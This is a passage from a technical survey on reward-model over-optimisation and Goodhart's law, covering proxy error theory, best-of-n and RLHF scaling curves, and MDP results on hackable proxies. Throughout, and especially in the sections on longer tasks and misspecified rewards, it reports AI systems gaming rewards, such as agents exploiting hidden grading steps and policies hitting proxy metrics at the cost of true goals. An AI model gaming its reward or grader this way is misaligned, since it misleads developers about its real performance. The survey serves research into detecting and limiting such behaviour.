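Dependence between the error and the true reward can make selection harmful even when the error is normal and averages zero at every level of true reward. Suppose half of all outputs have a true reward of 1 and errors with standard deviation 0.5, while the other half have a true reward of −1 and errors with standard deviation 2. At a score of 1.5, about 84% of outputs are good. A score of 4 is six standard deviations above the average score for good outputs but only 2.5 above the average for bad ones, so practically every output with that score is bad.

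Gui and colleagues prove that when a proxy's errors are normally distributed, the true reward approaches the level at which those errors vary most as selection on the proxy gets stricter, provided there is only one such level. If that level is below average, strict enough selection does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, the true reward declined even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

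Kwa and colleagues give a similar example to show that unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough to ensure good outcomes. The true reward is standard normal, and the proxy has a normal error with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. They state that the average true reward of outputs scoring above t goes to zero as t increases. The limit is actually 1, because among outputs with large errors, those with a true reward near 1 need slightly less error to pass the threshold. Their broader point still holds, since the true reward is unbounded but its average among the selected outputs approaches only 1. The average also falls from 0.74 for scores above 1 to 0.32 for scores above 4, before climbing slowly towards 1.

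In the worst case, the average true reward falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a heavier tail where the true reward is lower.

### Four outcomes in the limit

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the independence assumption and sorts the possible outcomes into four classes. It considers the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m, and lets m rise to its maximum.

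| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and true reward above m | Average true reward above m |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Goes to its minimum |

Only the strong outcome implies that selection ends in harm. The weak class includes cases where the true reward levels off, or rises and then returns to its starting point.

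In Majka and El-Mhamdi's first case, G and ξ are jointly normal. Above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately the regression slope times m, so if the slope is positive, it grows without limit and the outcome is benign. The correlation still goes to zero, because the scores above m lie in a range of width roughly Var(M)/m, which shrinks as m rises, while the variation in true reward among outputs with equal scores stays the same. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both quantities have light tails, but they assume that Var(G) > Var(ξ), which excludes a negative slope. With the variances of 1 and 4 and covariance of −1.5 used earlier, the slope is negative and the average true reward falls without limit, which is the strong outcome.

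In their second case, the true reward G is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are more common where G is small. With the smallest possible error set to 1,

P(ξ > x | G) = exp(−G(xᵏ⁻¹ − 1)) for x ≥ 1,

where a larger k gives the error a lighter tail. Multiplying by the density e^(−G) gives exp(−Gxᵏ⁻¹). Among outputs with an error above x, the true reward is therefore exponential with mean 1/xᵏ⁻¹. Since extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, the average true reward above a threshold m is about 1/mᵏ⁻¹, which goes to zero, its minimum. At m = 10, it is about 0.01 for k = 3 and 0.001 for k = 4, so the lighter tail does more damage.

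The error in this case follows a power law when averaged over all outputs. But its tail is as light as a normal distribution's for k = 3 and any fixed G. The heavy tail arises only because outputs with very low true reward have much larger errors, so the harm comes from the error's dependence on true reward. This is one specially chosen distribution, so it does not show how often real errors behave this way.

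Classifying cases by their limiting behavior can also miss harm at realistic levels of selection. In the exploit example, no exploit scores above 10, so above that score the proxy equals the true reward and the example belongs to the class "none". But best-of-n would need about 10²³ candidates to reach such scores, and with 1,000 candidates it yields a true reward of −1.97.

### How often the true reward can turn

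Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, name four ways the true reward can change under best-of-n as n grows: monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise and then a fall), reward grokking (a fall and then a rise) and immediate decline. They state that every bounded, non-negative true reward follows one of these patterns, so it has at most one turning point.

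The claim is false at that level of generality. Let the calibration curve be

q(x) = c + 0.361x − 0.641x² + 0.333x³,

where x is the proxy rank and c is any non-negative constant. The average of xᵏ for the best of n is n/(n + k), which gives the following values.

| Candidates n | Average true reward above c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 |

The true reward rises, falls and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule that uses the slope of q at its two ends to distinguish the four patterns. Both slopes are positive here, so the rule would predict monotonic improvement.

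Khalaf and colleagues' proof has a gap because it applies a theorem about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with n. That function is q(u) × (1/n + ln u), and its average over the winner's rank is the derivative of V(n). For each n, the function changes sign once, at u = e^(−1/n).

Gui and colleagues supply the condition on q that the theorem needs, which is that V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve. The curve above turns twice, at ranks of about 0.42 and 0.87. If q rises to a single peak at rank u* and then falls, the proof is short. Dividing V(n + 1) − V(n) by u*ⁿ gives each rank u's contribution a factor of (u/u*)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows for ranks below u* and grows for ranks above it. So once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one can help. The theorem doesn't show that decline is inevitable, because a calibration curve that never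 falls also satisfies it.

Khalaf and colleagues based an algorithm, HedgeTune, on their theorem. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which the derivative of V(n) is zero. If the curve has a single peak, this is the best n. The cubic curve has a peak near n = 2 and a trough near n = 10, and the derivative is zero at both, so a solver could return either. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but is more likely to pick one with a higher score.

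In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a prompt and made the proxy decrease as the true reward increased at the top of the ranking. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

### Tail calibration in real reward models

Standard tests of reward models average over all outputs and can miss errors among the highest-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues instead measure tail excess, the average true reward of the top-ranked fraction minus the average for all outputs. A negative value means the top-ranked outputs are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect tail excess, but measuring it requires the true reward of a sample of outputs.

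They applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. The excess in the top eighth was negative in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Selecting with three other models, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, reduced the share from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. Light-tailed scores on chat text, like those Kwa and colleagues measured for Starling 7B-alpha, are therefore weak evidence of whether selection will help on another task. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of whether selection would make outcomes worse.

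Selection can also start to reduce accuracy when a reward model's input changes. Gui and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model to choose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and then fell by 6.0 points. The missing question may not be the cause, because accuracy no longer clearly declined when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

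Gui and colleagues also tested whether tail excess could guide the choice of n. They used half of the data to flag combinations with negative excess and choose a limit on n, then measured the result on the other half. In the six combinations with negative excess, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer selection rule applied to every combination gained almost as much on those six. Tail excess was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. Ranking accuracy can be a good predictor across real models even though a proxy with 99.8% accuracy can still lead to harm, as the exploit example shows.

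## Do measured over-optimisation curves fit the derivations?

To find out how often the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those ranked below them, researchers need the true reward of a very large number of outputs. Human judgements are too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, known as the gold model, in place of human judges. Most later experiments have copied this design.

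### The first curves

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded its average gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

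best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n formula peaks with a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, but it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

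The rising part of the curve, αd, agrees with the theory. When the true reward and the error are independent and normal, the gain from best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to d. That model doesn't produce the falling term, −βd², so one of its assumptions must be false for the real errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

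The formula's falling term would appear if the average true reward at proxy rank u included a term β ln(1 − u), which lowers the reward by about 2.3β each time 1 − u shrinks tenfold. For the best of n candidates, the average of ln(1 − u) is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which falls at the same rate as −KL when n is large. The theory allows errors like this but doesn't predict them.

The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large d. There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so their gold-model scores have a minimum, and no policy's average score can be below it. The formula nevertheless falls without limit as d grows, which Gao and colleagues interpret as an unbounded loss.

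The gold score peaked and declined at a much larger KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

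### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so the improvement came almost entirely from the smaller β, the coefficient of the term that causes the decline.

Training a reward model once on four times as many comparisons also clearly raised the gold score, while training it four times on the original comparisons made no difference. Learning theory would lead us to expect this, since repeating a comparison adds no information about the annotator's preferences.

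Larger reward models also did better in later experiments. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of collecting preferences and training, and found consistently higher gold scores with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones.

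Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a less reliable guide. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others only gave a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. Within one training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

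These results fit the change-of-measure argument, since a judge's accuracy on human stories need not carry over to stories the policy writes. They don't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods.

### Training without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. The policy's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

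With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after the first quarter of the data and then got worse. No example had been repeated by then, so repetition did not cause the decline. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d like their best-of-n formula, so we can't tell from these measurements which form is right.

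Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many outputs that the comparisons leave unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. The dataset contains two comparisons. A beats B in one, and B beats A in the other. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. Giving A and B 50% each is optimal, but so is giving them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense.

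This argument proves that bad solutions exist but not that training finds them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small network on a single comparison in a simulated task. All three methods raised the probability of some sequences that were not in the data.

A weaker penalty is not always harmful. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the DPO penalty fifty-fold, the peak gold rating rose from about 360 to 1,120. The policy with the weakest penalty had a KL divergence of only about 0.9 nats at its peak rating, so the rating could begin to decline at higher divergences.

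### How much reward the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

Their model has a fixed list of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy then picks a suitable response using the results of those comparisons, while the reference policy picks one without any information about rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at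 most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The limit from the data has a separate proof.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. They carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average.
2. Let Z be the largest amount by which a suitable response from the comparisons exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. The expected gain is at most the average of Z, and on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable.
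3. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − average)) over those responses. Each of these terms averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

This limit is close to the best possible. If annotators use all their comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, they learn the full ranking of those responses. A policy that picks the best suitable one gains about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))) when M is large and K does not restrict it. For large M, the limit is at most about √2 times this gain.

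The gain that the data can support therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p at 1%, it is at most 4.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and at most 4.7σ for 3 million.

The law describes only the highest gain a policy can achieve, not any decline after that. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward of each response given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so allowing a larger K can never make the optimised policy worse. Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster than ln(pM) risks over-optimisation, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

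They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses to up to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also tried a softer method that reweights responses by an exponential of their proxy score.

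The formula a + b√(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance in these peaks when the labels always followed the gold score, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the figure was 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M.

A formula based on ln M, without the square root, did almost as well, at 99.0%. Over this range of M, ln M only doubles, and a straight line in ln M never differs from the square-root curve by more than about 4% of the curve's total rise. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted better for the larger proxies, but neither formula was clearly better for the smallest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

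It is also weaker evidence for the explanation. Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on new prompts, so practically none of the responses had appeared in a comparison. In their model, a policy can gain nothing by choosing among such responses. With a real reward model it can, because similar responses tend to have similar rewards, which contradicts the assumption that rewards are independent. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough measure of this kind of generalisation, but the proof does not cover it.

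The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. For all four prompts the researchers examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones. The distributions differed most clearly from a normal distribution in the tails, where best-of-n selects. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the proxy rewards, so it's still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

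### Do larger policies over-optimise more?

The overfitting argument predicts that larger policies should over-optimise more, because a larger network can represent more policies and so has more ways to exploit the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no such effect. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The comparison covered only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

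The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Here is one proxy from each task.

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | What larger policies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | Short commutes and gentle driving | High average speed | Stopped their cars on the ramp, so traffic on the highway never slowed |
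| Managing an epidemic | Health, the economy and political cost | Health and the economy only | Imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection |
| Giving insulin | Low total cost | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, which cost more than it saved |
| The game *Riverraid* | Game score | Surviving while shooting little | Survived longer and scored more |

The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at a certain policy size, so results from smaller policies would have given little warning. Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In a *Riverraid* experiment, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

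Differences in design may explain why these results disagree with those of Gao and colleagues. Pan and colleagues trained small control networks from scratch on hand-written rewards, most of which omitted or underweighted something important. Gao and colleagues started with language models that could already answer the prompts and trained their proxies on gold labels.

More recent work on language models doesn't show a consistent effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest of their three models, with 1 billion parameters, declined most. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, which may be why they did worse.

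*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded their answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked its grading. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. This share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, at nearly the same rate for all three sizes. Despite this rise, the panel gave larger policies higher scores overall.

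In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scaling reduced reward hacking, but the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with two kinds of judge, each with 4 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached its highest gold rating after about 130 training steps and then declined. A policy half that size peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. The largest policy still had the highest peak. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies also reached higher ratings, but the largest peaked at step 450. Policy size alone therefore cannot explain the early decline with the reasoning judge.

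### Exploits that training does not find

A larger class of policies can contain worse exploits. Wahi points out that if one class includes another, its largest possible overstatement is at least as big as the smaller class's, since it contains all the same policies. This does not determine which policy training will choose, so training may never reach the worse exploits.

Suppose a small model can produce responses A and B, and a larger model can also produce C.

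| Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −10 |

The largest possible overstatement rises from 1 to 12 when C becomes available. But B has the highest proxy reward, so even an exact optimiser chooses B with either model.

If C had a proxy reward of 5, an exact optimiser would choose it, but training might miss it. Suppose the reference policy produces C once in a billion responses, and training samples ten million. The chance that C appears is about 1%. If it doesn't appear, training can make it more likely only indirectly, for example by rewarding responses that resemble it.

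Increasing the size of a model can also change how likely it is to produce C. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger language models may imitate human demonstrations more accurately, which could make them less likely to produce strange text that fools a reward model. In the highway task, by contrast, stopping a car is a simple action that the smaller networks could probably represent too. Greater size may have mattered there because it helped the networks learn during training that stopping increased the reward.

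### What the gold score misses

A gold model's scores can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-n selected using the proxy for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that let water damage passing vehicles, and its gold score was higher, at 0.55.

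Errors in the gold model can distort a measured curve in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy can exploit it, and the gold score keeps rising while real quality falls. The gold model might also underrate good but unusual text, which would look like a decline in quality. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be correlated, so results from this setup may not transfer to human judges.

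Raychev and colleagues found signs of this problem. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating peaked. Their gold model had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it matched those votes on 79% of new pairs. When they asked a different language model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with chance.

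An independent judge doesn't always find a clear decline, either. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, with a reward based on each chart's structure. The researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, twice the usual number, and had GPT-4o score the results separately. Both scores rose for most of the run. After step 1,500, the GPT-4o score fell from 3.6 to 3.5, too small a drop to count as clear over-optimisation.

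### Longer tasks

Most of the language-model curves above come from policies that give a single response to each prompt. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves reward hacking in multi-turn training to future work, and suggests it may be worse there because a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions. Existing measurements of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) mostly compare finished models instead of tracking the proxy and true reward through a long training run, so they can't show whether the same curves appear.

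Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to exploit a score. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents and measured a "reward hacking gap" for each attempt. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps, contrary to what the overfitting argument predicts.

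In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tool-using agents exploited the scoring more often as tasks grew from two steps to seven, and the rate rose most steeply for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning. But the type of step mattered as well as the number, because much of the increase came at the fifth step, the first that involved hidden data or a recomputed grade, where agents could no longer fully check their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined reinforcement learning with other methods, had exploit rates of 0% in all four task families.

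Exploits can also spread within a single long session, without any change to the model's weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover an exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Part of this persistence may come from differences between models and games, because sessions with one exploit are more likely to involve a model and a game for which exploits are easy to find.

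## Which results about misspecified rewards carry over to sequential decisions?

Several theorems about misspecified rewards apply to robots and software agents that make a sequence of decisions. None of them assumes a small model class or independent data, but their assumptions about the optimiser differ.

### Expected reward is linear

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a starting distribution, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ on future rewards. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often it takes each action in each state:

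η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t).

The sum runs over all times t. The policy's expected total reward is then

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is linear in η, however complicated the environment is. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

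Suppose a delivery robot alternates between a loading bay and a corridor, and is equally likely to start in either. It hurries with probability p in the bay and q in the corridor. However it acts, it visits both places equally often, so the polytope is a square with coordinates p and q. The proxy reward counts deliveries, giving 2 for hurrying in the bay and 1 for hurrying in the corridor. Its expected value is proportional to 2p + q.

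Every local maximum of a linear function on a polytope is also a global maximum. But training adjusts a network's weights, and occupancy is not linear in the weights, so the difficulties of non-convex training remain.

### Nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if the available policies include an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small variation of it), an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

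The geometry gives a short proof.

1. Keep only the part of each reward vector that lies along the polytope, and scale both to length 1. Call them a (proxy) and b (true), with angle θ between them.
2. Start from a policy inside the open set and move its occupancy measure a small distance in the direction a − b.
3. The proxy changes in proportion to a·(a − b) = 1 − cos θ, and the true reward in proportion to b·(a − b) = −(1 − cos θ). Unless θ is zero, the proxy rises and the true reward falls.

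The theorem involves no optimiser, so we can't use it to predict what training will do. Suppose the robot's true reward is 2p + 0.5q. Moving from (p, q) = (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6) raises the proxy from 1.7 to 1.8 and lowers the true reward from 1.55 to 1.5, so the proxy is hackable. But both rewards are highest at p = q = 1, so an exact optimiser of the proxy also maximises the true reward.

Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. For example, if three policies have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that gives them 1, 1 and 2 is unhackable even though it doesn't distinguish the first two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this result, which requires that the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally. The same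 paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment, but finds no matching exception for finite sets.

The open-set premise requires a rich policy class. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so its set of policies has a lower dimension than the polytope and contains no open set. The proof can instead assume that, at some setting of the weights, the gradients of the proxy and the true reward are both nonzero and point in different directions. A small weight change along the normalised proxy gradient minus the normalised true-reward gradient then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

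### Leaving out something that matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study proxies that depend on only some of the features in the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the result by saying that optimising such a proxy can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions. The main assumption is that resources are limited. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it, move the freed resources to a measured feature and raise the proxy further. So when the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its minimum.

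For example, a scheduling system divides 10 units of hospital staff time between reducing waiting lists (x) and follow-up care (y), which must get at least 0.01 units. The proxy reward is x, and the true reward is ln x + ln y.

| Waiting lists x | Follow-up care y | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The final true reward falls without limit as the minimum for y approaches zero. Any system that pushes x above 8 leaves patients worse off than at the start, even if it doesn't optimise exactly.

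Limited resources alone don't imply that the true reward will decline. If the true reward were 3x + y, it would rise from 14 to about 30 as follow-up care disappeared. If it were x + 3y, it would fall steadily from 26 to about 10. For the true reward to rise and then fall, as in the table, the omitted feature has to become more valuable relative to the measured one as it becomes scarcer.

### How the boundary causes decline

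Karwowski and colleagues explain how the true reward can fall in an MDP even though both rewards are linear. They consider steepest ascent, which moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this direction is the proxy vector itself, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to follow that face, which may lower the true reward.

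The robot starts at p = q = ½ and moves in the direction (2, 1) until p reaches 1, at the point (1, ¾). After that only q can increase, so the path follows the edge to (1, 1). The outcome depends on the true reward.

| True reward | Angle to proxy | At the start | On reaching the edge | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p + 0.5q | 13° | 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| 2p − q | 53° | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
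| p − 1.5q | 83° | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.50 |

In the last two rows, hurrying in the corridor does harm, perhaps because people walk there. The true reward declines in both rows, but it ends below its starting value only in the last.

Ascent along a face can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. The second angle is 27° here. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each turn. As the path becomes less aligned with the proxy, further optimisation carries more risk of lowering the true reward.

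They measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies. The true reward declined in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The decline was larger when the angle between the true and proxy rewards was larger and when agents gave more weight to future rewards, but the number of states made no detectable difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often the decline occurs with rewards that people design or learn from data.

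### A rule for stopping early

If a developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, the geometry also gives a stopping rule. Training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy)/(distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy vector).

Dividing the left side by the length of the proxy vector gives the cosine of the angle φ between the proxy and the direction of movement. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy could be as much as φ + θ from that direction, so it could fall if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for θ up to 180°, but it fails above 90°. At 180°, for example, the true reward could be the exact reverse of the proxy, yet the formula would never stop a path along which the proxy rises.

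With θ = 53°, sin θ is 0.8. The robot's cosine is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the edge, so the rule stops the robot when it reaches the edge, where 2p − q is highest. But 0.4p + 2.2q is also 53° from the proxy. If that were the true reward, it would rise from 1.3 at the start to 2.05 at the stopping point, and continuing would raise it to 2.6. Stopping would lose 42% of the available gain.

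In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer could obtain a more accurate proxy upon reaching the stopping point and then continue. They prove that this reaches the true optimum if the developer can make the proxy's error as small as necessary.

The guarantee applies to any sequence of policies, so it doesn't depend on steepest ascent or exact optimisation. But it requires a correct upper limit on θ and a way to measure distances between occupancy measures, neither of which is easy to get for a language model.

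### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The angle gives weight to every state and action, including ones that no sensible policy would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a positively correlated proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this one compares the optimised policy with a starting point.

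If the robot's starting policy is the reference, the three true rewards in the table have correlations of 0.97, 0.62 and 0.30 with the proxy. Only the last makes the proxy hackable in this sense, so a positive correlation doesn't prevent harm from exact optimisation.

A change-of-measure argument gives a guarantee for any policy, optimal or not. We write ρ for the correlation and measure each reward's gain per step in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy.

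1. Write the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy.
2. Let χ² be the reference policy's average of (w − 1)², where w is the new policy's occupancy divided by the reference policy's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can gain at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
3. Therefore, gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]/ρ.

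For the true reward 2p − q, moving from the start to (1, 1) doubles the frequency of hurrying and eliminates going slowly, so χ² = 1. In the original units, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.43, and the actual gain is 0.5. For the true reward p − 1.5q, the formula does not guarantee any gain. Like the earlier change-of-measure bounds, it requires coverage.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that the reference policy in this definition can be chosen freely. If the reference is an expert, a policy that does worse may still be very useful. Comparing performance with that of a single policy also doesn't distinguish a slight loss from a disaster.

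### How much information a safe objective needs

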